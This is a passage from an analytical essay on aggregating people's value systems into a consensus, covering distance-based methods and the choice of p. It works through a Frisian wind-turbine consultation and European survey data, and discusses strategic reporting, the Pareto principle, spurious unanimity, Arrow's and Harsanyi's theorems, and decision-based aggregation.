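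A resident might give 30 points to the municipality taking the lead, 40 to home generation, 10 to the market and 20 to clustering. Her scores are then 100 for cost-effectiveness, 100 for cooperation, 90 for the landscape, 80 for leadership and 70 for self-determination. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six policies, so every resident's score for it is 100 and it always ranks first, perhaps tied with other values. Nobody can tell from the points alone whether a resident doesn't care about cost.

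Siebert and colleagues use the written reasons to correct this, on the theory that people who deliberate about a choice will mention the values behind it. They make three corrections:

- If a participant justifies a policy by a value that ranks below others she doesn't mention, they treat those others as irrelevant to that policy for her.
- If her reasons for two policies point to opposite priorities, they remove from each policy the value she mentioned only for the other.
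- If two values tie and she mentions only one of them anywhere, they put that one first.

Suppose the resident justifies clustering by the landscape alone. The first correction removes cost-effectiveness and cooperation from clustering, so each falls from 100 to 80. The landscape, still at 90, now ranks first.

To test the method, two evaluators read participants' points and reasons and compared pairs of values on their behalf. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined corrections matched them 3.31 times as often as the points alone did. But they agreed on only 122 (45%) of the 269 comparisons they both made. Some of the disagreement may be because they saw only pairs that the methods ranked differently. A bigger limitation is that the evaluators read the same reasons that the corrections rely on, and nobody asked the participants themselves. The test is therefore good evidence that using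 the reasons brings the estimates closer to what an outside reader would infer, but weaker evidence about what the residents value.

### What the Frisians agree on

Lera-Leri and colleagues aggregated 795 of these estimated value systems, giving everyone the same influence. The table shows each value's average position in the consensus ranking, where 1 is the top.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
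|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

They treat differences of up to 0.05 as ties, so cost-effectiveness and the landscape share first place at p = 1. Cost-effectiveness leads alone at every p they report from 2 to 10. At p = ∞ all five values tie. This happens when every value has at least one person who ranks it first and one who ranks it last, because each value then lands at 3, the midpoint between positions 1 and 5. Almost any large group with varied opinions would get the same result.

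Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduces the largest disagreement from three positions to two and increases the mean disagreement by 8%. The people far from the majority gain from this change only because the consensus no longer ranks anything.

The judgements are harder to aggregate because the estimates are only 1 if a value is relevant to a policy for a given person and 0 if it is not. With p = 2, the consensus is the share of people who have a 1. The highest shares are 45.2% for leadership when the municipality takes the lead, 39.6% for self-determination in home generation, and 34.9% for the landscape in clustering. With p = 1, every entry is 0 because no share reaches half. With p = ∞, every entry is 0.5, so a council could not use either of these last two tables to distinguish the six policies.

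For other values of p, one can work out the consensus c from the share s of people with a 1:

c / (1 − c) = (s / (1 − s))^(1/(p − 1))

This keeps the entries in the same order but pushes them all towards 0.5 as p grows. About three people linked leadership to becoming a major energy supplier, while about 360 linked it to the municipality taking the lead:

| p | Leadership and major supplier | Leadership and municipality in charge |
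|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

At p = 10, an opinion held by three people counts almost as much as one held by 360. This doesn't seem like fairness to a minority, since the other 792 people simply didn't connect leadership with that policy.

The largest disagreement falls from 1 to 0.5 between p = 1 and p = ∞, but the mean disagreement rises from about 0.09 to 0.5, more than fivefold. (Lera-Leri and colleagues give a sevenfold rise, which does not fit the averages they publish.)

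### Religion and permissiveness in Europe

In the second case, Lera-Leri and colleagues use the European Values Study and treat each of 34 countries as one individual with two values, religiosity and permissiveness. A country's priority for religiosity is the share of its respondents who consider religion important, and the remaining share is its priority for permissiveness. The country's judgements of divorce and same-sex parents come from the answers of religious and other respondents, as in Serramia and colleagues' analysis of the same survey.

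The consensus priority for religiosity depends on both p and the influence weights:

| p | Equal influence | Influence by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, the combined value system for Europe favours permissiveness at p = 2 and religiosity at p = 3. Large countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain favour permissiveness, but a higher p gives more influence to the most religious countries because they are further from the middle than the least religious ones.

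The figure of 0.58 is the midpoint between Georgia, where 94% of respondents consider religion important, and Czechia, where 22% do. The other 32 countries could have any priorities between these two without changing it. Leaving out Georgia would reduce it to about 0.545, because Montenegro, at 87%, would then have the highest percentage.

Population makes no difference at p = ∞ because the formula applies the weight k_i after raising each disagreement to the power p, so the factor k_i^(1/p) approaches 1 as p grows. Salas-Molina and colleagues multiply each disagreement by the person's influence before raising it to the power p, so influence still counts at p = ∞. With their method and approximate current populations, the European consensus would be about 0.50 instead of 0.58, and Germany and Poland would determine it instead of Georgia and Czechia.

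Some of the published numbers are also just one of many equally good solutions. When every country has equal influence, 17 countries are above 0.5 and 17 are below. The two in the middle are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51, and any number between them minimises the sum of disagreements. The published 0.504 puts religiosity first, but 0.49 gives the same sum and would put permissiveness first.

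The same thing happens with the judgements at p = ∞, because the formula limits only the largest disagreement in the whole table. That disagreement is over same-sex parents by the standard of permissiveness, where Iceland has 0.70 and Azerbaijan −0.85. The midpoint is about −0.08, so in the consensus same-sex parenting demotes permissiveness. Other entries can vary without increasing the largest disagreement. For example, the consensus on divorce by the standard of religiosity could be anything from about −0.21 to 0.27. This is probably why the 2022 and 2024 papers give different judgements of divorce by the standard of permissiveness, 0.234 and 0.159, from the same data.

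Treating countries as individuals also affects the result. If 22% of Czechs consider religion important, Czechia may have a devout minority and an indifferent majority rather than a mild interest in religion overall. Aggregating people instead of countries, with a 1 for those who consider religion important and a 0 for everyone else, would give exactly 0.5 at p = ∞. Religiosity comes out ahead at p = ∞ only because the researchers grouped people by country first.

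Lera-Leri and colleagues say that the European study illustrates their method and is not meant as an analysis of European values. It does show that changing a technical setting in the method can change which value comes out as preferred for the whole continent.

### Are the labels "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" right?

Following González-Pachón and Romero, Lera-Leri and colleagues call the consensus at p = 1 utilitarian and the one at p = ∞ egalitarian. Salas-Molina and colleagues explain the two principles in terms of welfare. Under the utilitarian principle, a gain for a well-off group has the same social value as an equal gain for a disadvantaged group, while under the egalitarian principle only the welfare of the worst off counts. These are reasonable summaries of Bentham and Rawls, but the formula measures disagreement rather than welfare.

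An example from Salas-Molina and colleagues shows the difference. A city must choose between a parking lot and a bike lane. Most people drive, and the cyclists are the worst-off group. They say Bentham's principle favours the parking lot and Rawls's favours the bike lane. In the formula, each person who prefers the parking lot counts as 1 and each person who prefers the bike lane counts as 0. With p = 1, the consensus is 1, the parking lot, as expected. With p = ∞, it is 0.5, a tie. The cyclists' disadvantage doesn't affect the result because the formula has no input for who is worst off.

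The labels don't fit even if the judgements do measure welfare. Suppose that each number is the amount a person would gain or lose from an option:

| Option | Gains and losses | Total | Median | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, −0.9 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.4 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | −0.2 for four people, 1 for the fifth | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.3 for everyone | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

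A utilitarian prefers B to A because B has the higher total, but the median ranks A first. Ranking by totals is the same as ranking by means, so p = 2 fits the label "utilitarian" better than p = 1 does. An egalitarian who cares about the worst off prefers D to C, since C harms four people to benefit one. The midpoint ranks C first because it moves towards whoever is furthest from the others, even if that person is far better off.

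The p = ∞ formula also measures disagreement by entry rather than by person. It minimises the largest disagreement about any one judgement, so someone who disagrees moderately with every entry may be further from the consensus overall than the person with the largest single disagreement.

The labels are defensible when people mainly want the consensus to resemble their own views. Disagreement is then a kind of loss, p = 1 minimises the total loss, and p = ∞ minimises the largest individual loss. This assumption might hold for a municipality that wants to publish a statement of its values. It is less plausible for a decision about wind turbines, since a resident's welfare depends on what the council builds and where she lives. The resident who answered −0.9 may live 20 kilometres from the site, and one of those who answered 0.6 may live next to it.

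Measuring welfare would require using the survey differently. Marion Collewet, a researcher at Leiden, presented one way to do this in Amsterdam (ILLC, *10 November 2022, Computational Social Choice Seminar, Marion Collewet*, 2022). Her method uses the way people divide a limited budget to estimate how much they would benefit from public projects, then combines these benefits into a measure of social welfare.

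### Reasons to exaggerate

People who know how a council will combine their answers may not answer honestly, a problem that Lera-Leri and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose each of the five residents wants the consensus to be as close as possible to her own judgement. With p = 2, the consensus is 0.32, which the resident at 0.5 thinks is too low. She can raise it to 0.42 by reporting 1. With p = ∞, the consensus is −0.05. The same lie would raise it to 0.05, or the resident at −0.9 could lower it to −0.1 by reporting −1.

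In a large group, one person can move the midpoint between the highest and lowest answers far more than the mean. If 1,375 people report 0.6 and one reports −1, the mean is about 0.599 and the midpoint is −0.2. A high p therefore rewards exaggeration most and gives a single careless or malicious answer the most influence.

With p = 1, nobody gains by exaggerating. The resident at −0.9 is already below the median, so reporting −1 changes nothing. She could move the median only by reporting a number above it, which could only move it further from her.

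In *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980), the economist Hervé Moulin studied choices where each person has an ideal outcome on a line and likes outcomes less the further they are from that ideal in either direction. He proved that a rule that uses only the reported ideals and treats everyone alike never lets anyone gain by lying if and only if it takes the median of the reports together with a set of fixed numbers, where the set has one more number than there are people.

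Different choices of the fixed numbers can produce rules other than the ordinary median. With five residents and six fixed numbers, the result is the ordinary median if three of the fixed numbers are −1 and three are 1. If four are −1 and two are 1, the result is the second-lowest report, which is 0.5 in the example. A council that wants to be cautious about harm could use such a rule to give pessimists more say without rewarding exaggeration. No choice of the fixed numbers gives the mean or the midpoint.

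With an even number of people, the rule must also specify which of the two middle reports to use. Averaging them would bring back the incentive to exaggerate, because each of the two people in the middle could pull the average towards the value she prefers.

The main weakness of this argument for p = 1 is its assumption that people want the consensus to be close to their own judgement. A resident may care more about what the council does. Suppose five residents judge clustering's effect on the landscape at −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with a median of 0.1. The resident at −0.6 thinks that clustering spoils the landscape but wants it anyway because it is cheap. If she reports 1, the median rises to 0.3 and clustering looks better. Her ideal consensus for this entry is 1, not her real judgement, so Moulin's theorem doesn't imply that she should report honestly.

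Estimating value systems from points and written reasons makes such manipulation harder, because participants don't enter judgements directly. But they still choose which reasons to write, so someone who wants the council to see the landscape as relevant to clustering only has to mention it.

### Choosing p

Lera-Leri and colleagues leave the choice of p to the decision-maker but offer a procedure for choosing it. It starts by calculating the consensus for many values of p and finding the transition point, where the consensus is equally far from the results at p = 1 and p = ∞. They call values of p below this point utilitarian and those above it egalitarian. They also find a limit point, beyond which the consensus is practically the same as at p = ∞.

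| Data | Transition point | Limit point |
|---|---|---|
| Frisian rankings of values | About 3 | 13 |
| Frisian tables of values and policies | About 3 | 15 |
| European priorities | Between 2 and 3 | 6 |
| European judgements | Between 2 and 3 | 7 |

Because these points depend on the data, the same p can be on different sides of the transition for judgements and for priorities. In the 2022 paper, p = 2.5 with population weights counted as egalitarian for judgements but slightly utilitarian for priorities. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore recommend allowing a different p for each. The decision-maker should also weigh the fall in the largest disagreement against the rise in the mean disagreement.

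This procedure is a useful check on how far the result depends on p. A policymaker who learns that Europe's preferred value changes between p = 2 and p = 3 knows that the survey alone does not settle the question. But the procedure gives her no reason to choose one side of the change over the other. It also shows her every possible consensus before she chooses p, so she can pick the one she already wanted. Fixing p in advance would prevent this, but she would then not know where the change occurs.

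Salas-Molina and colleagues avoid choosing a single p by minimising a weighted sum of the distances for several values of p, so that each stakeholder can favour a different one. Adding the raw distances works poorly because they differ in size. In their test case, a Swedish forest plan for which seven recreationists compared five criteria, the distance was 184.17 for p = 1 and 4 for p = ∞, and the combined consensus was exactly the one for p = 1. They correct this by dividing each distance by the smallest value it can take when minimised alone. This balances the mixture, but somebody still has to decide which values of p to include.

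Abia Alonso and colleagues give more concrete advice, using participatory budgets, in which residents vote on projects for their city to fund. They recommend p = 1 when turnout is high and representative, and p = ∞ when a minority needs special care, as with replacing stairs with ramps, which matters enormously to a few people and little to most others. Here p = ∞ helps if the people who need ramps hold the most extreme judgements and nobody is equally extreme on the other side. A single resident who considers ramps a terrible waste of money would have as much influence as all the wheelchair users together.

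They suggest an intermediate p to correct for unequal turnout. Only about 6.5% of residents voted in the Paris participatory budget in 2023, and studies of such budgets have found that low turnout benefits wealthier citizens. But a higher p gives more influence to people with unusual views, whatever their income. If the poorer participants have moderate views and a few rich ones have extreme views, a higher p makes the bias worse. Influence weights correct for turnout better. If poorer residents turn out at half the rate of richer ones, the city can double each poorer participant's k_i and use whatever p it would have used with full turnout.

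Abia Alonso and colleagues also advise trying to reconcile directly opposed judgements before aggregating them, since the consensus may otherwise be a judgement that nobody holds. If half of a town thinks that private gun ownership promotes security to degree 0.8 and the other half thinks it demotes security to the same degree, the consensus is 0 for every p above 1. At p = 1, any number from −0.8 to 0.8 is an equally good consensus.

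## When a consensus value system leads to decisions people reject

A group can combine its members' views before or after each member evaluates the options. Lera-Leri and colleagues combine them before, so a council using their method would form a consensus value system and then rank the options by it. The council could instead have each resident score the options by her own value system and then combine the scores. The two procedures can lead to different decisions even when all the residents want the same option.

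### Values first or people first

Sierra and colleagues describe both routes, using four aggregation functions. On the values-first route, one function combines each person's preferences under the separate values into an overall preference, and a second combines these across people. On the people-first route, a third function combines everyone's preferences under each value, and a fourth combines the results across values.

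With plain averages, the order makes no difference because both routes add up the same numbers, one for each person and value, and divide by how many there are. Weighted averages also give the same result by both routes if everyone gives the values the same weights.

Medians can disagree. Suppose three residents consider two values equally important and judge a policy as follows:

| Resident | Landscape | Low cost | Average |
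|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Third | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Median | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The median of the residents' overall scores is 0.2, so the policy looks good. But if the council takes the median for each value first, the policy demotes both values and scores −0.4. The results differ because the two residents who think the policy harms the landscape are not the same two who think it raises costs.

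Sierra and colleagues point out that each person may also combine values in her own way, so the order of aggregation matters in general. Even in the simplest case, where people have different priorities, averages taken in different orders can differ.

### A decision that nobody wants

Suppose two Frisian residents, Femke and Jelle, compare clustering the turbines with waiting for the market. Femke cares only about the landscape and Jelle only about low cost. Femke thinks clustering is excellent for the landscape and terrible for costs, while Jelle thinks the reverse. They agree that waiting would help both values slightly. The pairs in the table give the landscape first and low cost second.

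| | Priorities | Clustering | Waiting | Score for clustering | Score for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Femke | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0.2, 0.2) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Jelle | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0.2, 0.2) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Consensus | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 0.2 |

Both residents strongly prefer clustering, but their opposite judgements of it cancel out, so the consensus value system ranks waiting first. This violates the Pareto principle, a standard condition in economics, which requires a group to prefer one option to another whenever all its members do.

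Averaging corresponds to p = 2 in the distance method, and any other p above 1 gives the same consensus here. A more sophisticated method doesn't avoid the problem either if it aggregates judgements and priorities separately and treats people alike. If the two residents swap priorities but keep their judgements, Femke cares only about cost and Jelle only about the landscape, so each scores clustering at −1 and prefers to wait. The method still receives the same judgements and the same two sets of priorities, so it must produce the same consensus. Since both residents want clustering before the swap and waiting after it, the consensus fails to match a unanimous preference in at least one of the two cases.

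The lost information is who holds which judgement. For averages, one can calculate how much this matters:

average of individual scores = consensus score + sum over values of Cov(w(v), α(v,a))

Cov is the covariance across people. It is positive for a value when people who give that value a high priority also tend to judge the action favourably by it. For clustering, the covariance is 0.5 for each value. Together, these covariances add 1 to the consensus score of 0, which gives the average individual score of 1.

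If everyone has the same priorities, or everyone makes the same judgements, the covariances are zero and averaging respects unanimity. This is an advantage of the shared grounding that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume. But the conflict can also arise when people are less single-minded than Femke and Jelle. If each gave the favoured value a priority of 0.65 and the other 0.35, both would still prefer clustering, by 0.3 to 0.2, and the consensus would still be to wait.

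The value systems estimated from the real consultation probably have positive covariances too. Siebert and colleagues derived each participant's priorities from the points she gave to relevant policies, so recording the landscape as relevant to clustering raises both her judgement of clustering and her priority for the landscape.

### Is the agreement spurious?

One could defend the consensus by arguing that Femke and Jelle's agreement shouldn't count for much. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, modern one. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many foreign goods and people that the old way of life will disappear. The others love the old way of life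 and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to fund it.

He starts from the claim that an outside observer needs reasons to rank one option above another. A preference alone is not such a reason, because it might be only a taste. The observer's reasons must therefore come from the reasons people have for their preferences. If those reasons conflict, the observer needs another principle to decide between them, and the Pareto principle does not supply one.

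In another version of the example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want the old way of life to end but dislike the poor becoming more comfortable, because comfortable poor people will demand more political power. Sentimentalists want the poor to be more comfortable but regret losing the old way of life. Each group thinks the good outweighs the bad, so both support the bridge. Femke and Jelle are a similar case, since they also make opposite judgements on both points.

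Economists had found the same problem in group decisions under uncertainty. A person's expected utility is a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities, just as Femke's score is a sum of priorities multiplied by judgements. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (1979), Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that if a group combines its members' probabilities and utilities separately, and its procedure respects unanimity about both probabilities and decisions, it must take its probabilities from a single member. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), utilitarian rules can satisfy the Pareto principle only if everyone starts from the same probabilities. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives another example of spurious unanimity, in which two sides agree to go to war because both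 are confident.

Mongin also considered a weaker principle, under which the observer must follow unanimous preferences only if people agree on both probabilities and utilities. This avoids the impossibility, but he rejected it because people can agree on both and still be a bad guide. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without telling each other what they saw. Both then say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. A person would say this only after drawing a white ball, so both must have drawn one, and the total is two, which is even. Residents who fill in a survey separately are in a similar position, because none of them can take account of what the others know.

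Mongin says that spurious unanimity commits the observer neither to the unanimous preference nor to its opposite. His argument is therefore not enough to justify the consensus value system's ranking, which reverses the unanimous preference by placing waiting above clustering. Anyone defending that ranking also has to defend averaging as a way of settling the conflict.

How good averaging is depends partly on who is right. If the judgements are about facts, such as what clustering will cost, there are four possibilities:

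| Who is right | Effects of clustering | Femke's score | Jelle's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Femke about both values | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Jelle about both values | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Each about the value they care about | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Each about the other value only | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |

If all four are equally likely, clustering has an expected score of 0 for each resident, and waiting is better. But if each resident has more than a 60% chance of being right about the value they care about, clustering has an expected score above 0.2 for both. People often know most about what matters to them, though they may also believe what is convenient for them. An average can't account for either tendency if it ignores which values each person cares about.

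If the judgements are not about facts, there may be no mistake to correct. Two mourners with different ideas of respect could want the same funeral because each finds it respectful, though for different reasons. Overruling them would leave both worse off by their own standards.

### Whose decision is it?

Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, argues that how much a unanimous preference should count depends on why the group is deciding. In his example, two people would share the profits of an investment that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. The first person gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the second gives them 10% and 90%. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9%, below the 10% needed to break even, so neither wants to invest. Averaging their probabilities gives 50% for each event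 and 25% for both, so the group should invest.

Nehring thinks the case for respecting their refusal is strong because the money is their own. They know each other's opinions and have nothing left to discuss, so telling them to act on the 25% means telling each of them that their own considered belief is wrong. One can object to telling them this because people may disagree about probabilities without being irrational, or because people have a right to make mistakes with their own money.

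Nehring then changes the example so that the two are trustees investing for a child. Their preferences no longer count in themselves, and their opinions serve only as evidence about what would benefit the child. He argues that the group may then rely on the combined probabilities and invest against both trustees' wishes. Oddly, he notes, either trustee would be right to refuse if solely responsible.

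A municipal consultation has elements of both cases. Residents will live with the turbines and pay the bills, so it is hard to justify a decision that all of them reject. Experts advising on the same question have less claim to have their preferences followed. The council also acts for children and future residents, who did not take part. Nehring leaves such mixed cases open, but the distinction suggests that a council needs a better reason to overrule its residents than to overrule its advisers.

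### The discursive dilemma

Courts face a similar conflict between agreeing on reasons and agreeing on a verdict. In another of Nehring's examples, a defendant owes damages only if he had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the harm. Three judges vote as follows:

| Judge | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second | No | Yes | Yes | No |
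| Third | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three premises has majority support, and together they require damages, yet every judge thinks the defendant owes nothing. In the original discursive dilemma, a majority of the judges, but not all, rejects the conclusion. Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised that dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). They proved that, for logically connected propositions such as two premises and their conjunction, no rule for combining opinions can meet three conditions and always give the group complete and consistent opinions. The rule must accept any consistent individual opinions, treat people alike, and decide every proposition in the same way, using only people's opinions about that proposition.

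Using a consensus value system is like voting on the premises, since the group's views on each value determine the ranking of options. Asking residents to score the options is like voting on the verdict. An important difference is that the judges agree on how the premises determine the verdict, while Femke and Jelle weigh the values differently. The judges' problem comes from their yes-or-no votes, whereas Femke and Jelle can express degrees.

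Requiring more than a two-thirds majority for each premise would solve this case, because three such majorities must have at least one judge in common. Nehring shows that this solution does not generalise. Suppose there are four or more criteria, and a decision requires meeting a certain number of them, more than one but fewer than all. Any rule that decides each criterion separately can then contradict a unanimous verdict, unless it lets one person decide everything. Mongin (2008) again attributes an impossibility result about judgements to the unanimity condition, and compares that result to those on spurious unanimity.

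One advantage of voting on the premises is that the group can explain its decision. A council that adopts clustering because all the residents like it must either contradict Femke or Jelle about whether clustering will help the landscape, or admit that it has no view.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

If the council combines residents' final rankings instead, it runs into a result by Kenneth Arrow. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he considered rules that turn the rankings of two or more people into one group ranking. Both the inputs and the result are weak orders. With three or more options, no rule meets all of these conditions:

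- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks x and y depends only on how its members rank x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group always follows.

The theorem applies to any step of value aggregation that turns several rankings into one, such as combining residents' rankings of the policies. It also applies to combining their rankings of the values by importance, as Lera-Leri and colleagues do with the Frisian data. In that case, the values take the place of the options.

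Ranking values by their average position, as at p = 2, violates independence. Suppose three residents rank the landscape first, cost second and self-determination third, and two rank cost first, self-determination second and the landscape third. Cost has an average position of 1.6 and the landscape 1.8, so cost comes first. If the last two residents then move self-determination to the bottom, the landscape's average improves to 1.4 and it overtakes cost, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two matters more.

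Arrow's theorem also applies within one person if she only has a ranking of the options under each value. The values then correspond to voters, and a "dictator" is a value that always overrides the others, as the most important value does under a lexicographic rule. This is less objectionable than a dictator in a group, since a person may reasonably decide that safety always comes first.

The theorem does not directly constrain the step in which a group averages numerical judgements such as α, because these contain more information than rankings. Adding up people's final scores respects unanimity, gives no one the power to dictate the result, and makes the comparison of two options independent of any third. But the numbers must be comparable between people. Suppose two residents each score waiting at 0.2 and clustering at 0.1, while a third scores them at 0.1 and 0.9. Clustering has the higher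 total. If the third resident uses larger numbers than the others for the same strength of feeling, dividing her scores by ten to correct for this gives waiting the higher total.

Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when people give options numerical scores, if those scores cannot be compared between people. In that case, rescaling each person's scores separately must leave the group ranking unchanged. Adding up scores requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss, while ranking options by their lowest score requires comparing how well off people are. Rescaling everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1 over the available options is an alternative, but it violates Arrow's independence condition because a new option can change the scales.

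McKinlay and colleagues mention Arrow's work in their review and conclude that choosing an aggregation method is itself a value-laden decision. They also find a lack of attempts to combine several utility functions, even though many researchers use them to represent values.

### Harsanyi's case for adding up

John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for weighted sums in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that each person and society as a whole rank lotteries by expected utility, that they all use the same probabilities, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant.

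The proof can be outlined in three steps:

1. If two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent, so society is too. Society's utility therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities.
2. Tossing a coin between two lotteries gives each person the average of their two expected utilities. Because society also maximises expected utility, it gives society the average of its two.
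3. A function that turns averages into averages in this way, for every possible mixture, must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

The theorem does not determine the weights, so someone still has to decide how much each person's utility counts. It also rules out caring about equality between people's utilities. For example, one coin toss might give either Femke or Jelle a utility of 1 and the other 0, while a second toss gives both 1 or both 0. Each person has the same prospects in both tosses, so society must be indifferent between them, although only the second guarantees equality.

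Harsanyi's theorem also applies within a person, with values in place of people. Suppose someone prefers an option that scores (0.45, 0.45) on two of her values to options that score (1, 0) and (0, 1). A coin toss between the other two options has an expected score of 0.5 on each value, so it beats the balanced option on both. Harsanyi's assumptions then imply that she prefers the toss to the balanced option, and so prefers at least one of the toss's two outcomes to it. To keep her original preference, she has to reject at least one of those assumptions. She could reply that one of her values scores 0 whichever way the coin lands.

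For groups, Harsanyi's argument supports adding up people's overall utilities, not averaging their judgements and priorities separately. If Femke's and Jelle's scores measure their utilities, clustering wins with any positive weights. The theorem can apply if they agree about clustering's effects but differ over what makes a landscape good. It does not apply if they disagree about the effects, because they then have different probabilities. The theorem's support for their unanimous choice therefore depends, like the objection about spurious unanimity, on whether their disagreement is about facts or values.

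### Minimal decision divergence

Abia Alonso and colleagues propose to keep a consensus value system but choose it for the decisions it leads to. They call this principle minimal decision divergence. Where the distance method compares judgements and priorities, theirs would compare decisions:

minimise (sum over people of D(V, V_i)^p)^(1/p)

V is a possible consensus value system, V_i is person i's value system, and D measures how much the decisions based on V and V_i differ. In a participatory budget, each citizen's value system would lead to a set of projects to fund, and D could count the projects that appear in only one of two sets.

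For Femke and Jelle, let D be 0 if two value systems lead to the same choice and 1 otherwise. Both residents choose clustering, so any value system that leads to clustering has a total divergence of 0. The averaged value system leads to waiting, so its divergence from each resident's value system is 1. The principle therefore rules it out for every p.

The principle does not determine which of the remaining value systems to adopt. Femke's and Jelle's are both acceptable, but they would lead to opposite decisions about a new policy that both agree is good for the landscape and bad for costs. One could choose, from the value systems with the least divergence, the one closest to the averages. If the priorities and the judgements of waiting stay the same, this raises the judgements of clustering from (0, 0) to just above (0.2, 0.2). The council would then reach the decision everyone wants by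 assuming that clustering is slightly good for both values, which neither resident believes.

When people disagree about a single choice between two options, p = 1 selects the majority's choice, so a bare majority with weak preferences defeats a large minority with strong ones. With p = ∞, every value system ties whenever two people disagree, because the largest divergence is always 1. If D instead counts the pairs of options that two rankings order differently, p = 1 gives a version of the Kemeny rule, an established voting method. Arrow's theorem applies to that rule, which violates the independence condition.

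Abia Alonso and colleagues describe tailored aggregation as "not existent yet", warn that it may be computationally intractable and leave its development to future work. It would require defining D for each kind of decision and then searching for the best value system. Small changes in a priority often leave a decision unchanged until one suddenly reverses it, so the regression methods that work for averages would not carry over directly. The number of possible decisions is also large. Thirty projects can form more than a billion selections, though the budget would exclude many.

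Even if only decisions matter, a vote may not be enough, because most residents don't take part. An estimate of their values can help to predict what they would choose. Abia Alonso and colleagues report that Serramia's group has combined votes with an estimate of society's values to select projects, and that the result satisfied participants and non-participants well. A consensus value system could also guide decisions on which nobody has voted. But a system fitted to this year's projects may diverge from people's wishes on next year's, so a city would have to fit it to a representative set of decisions.

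The principle also applies regardless of why people agree. It would require both Nehring's trustees and the people investing their own money to refuse the investment. A designer who thinks that some unanimity is spurious would have to add a test of people's reasons.

### Should anyone aggregate moral judgements?

Most of these arguments depend on the assumption that a group's moral views are worth combining. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) distinguishes several reasons for combining preferences. Economists often do it to measure how well off people are, assuming that people are better off when they get what they would want if rational and well informed. Institutions do it through voting to reach decisions. Adler focuses on a less familiar reason, based on the theory that moral facts consist in what a community of rational, well-informed and impartial advisers would prefer.

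On that theory, the advisers cannot all be wrong, so what they unanimously prefer is morally better. On other theories, such as one where moral facts depend on God's preferences, a whole community may be mistaken, and combining its opinions gives at most evidence about what is right. Femke and Jelle are not ideal advisers in any case, since at least one may be badly wrong about what clustering will do.

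The philosopher Michael Smith argues that fully rational advisers would all want the same things, which would make aggregation trivial. Adler doubts that rationality guarantees this, and he also doubts that moral preferences come in comparable amounts. It makes sense to say that curing Ron's headaches would improve his life more than a bigger television would, but it is strange to say that a law on factory farming would leave a believer in animal rights "morally better off" than a sceptic.

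If Adler is right, adding up scores is not a legitimate way around Arrow's theorem for moral preferences, because the scores don't measure anything. He instead considers rules that may leave some options unranked. He proves that if such a rule treats people alike and meets Arrow's other main conditions (with a slightly stronger form of Pareto), it must rank x at least as high as y exactly when everyone does. For Femke and Jelle, this rule ranks clustering above waiting, but among the 1,376 participants in the real consultation, a single dissenter would be enough to leave two policies unranked.

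His doubt about amounts applies more to priorities than to judgements. People can often measure how far a policy reduces inequality or the risk of accidents, and they can compare their estimates without comparing how strongly they feel. No such measure exists for a priority of 0.6 for the landscape, so it is hard to tell whether Femke's 0.6 means the same as Jelle's.

A council can also combine moral views because it has to decide and the residents have a claim to be heard, just as it holds votes for those reasons. It need not believe the result is morally correct. Adler thinks it plausible that a voting rule should respect unanimity whatever the voters' motives. On this view, the council should cluster the turbines if Femke and Jelle still want that after hearing each other's reasons, even if it suspects one of them is wrong.

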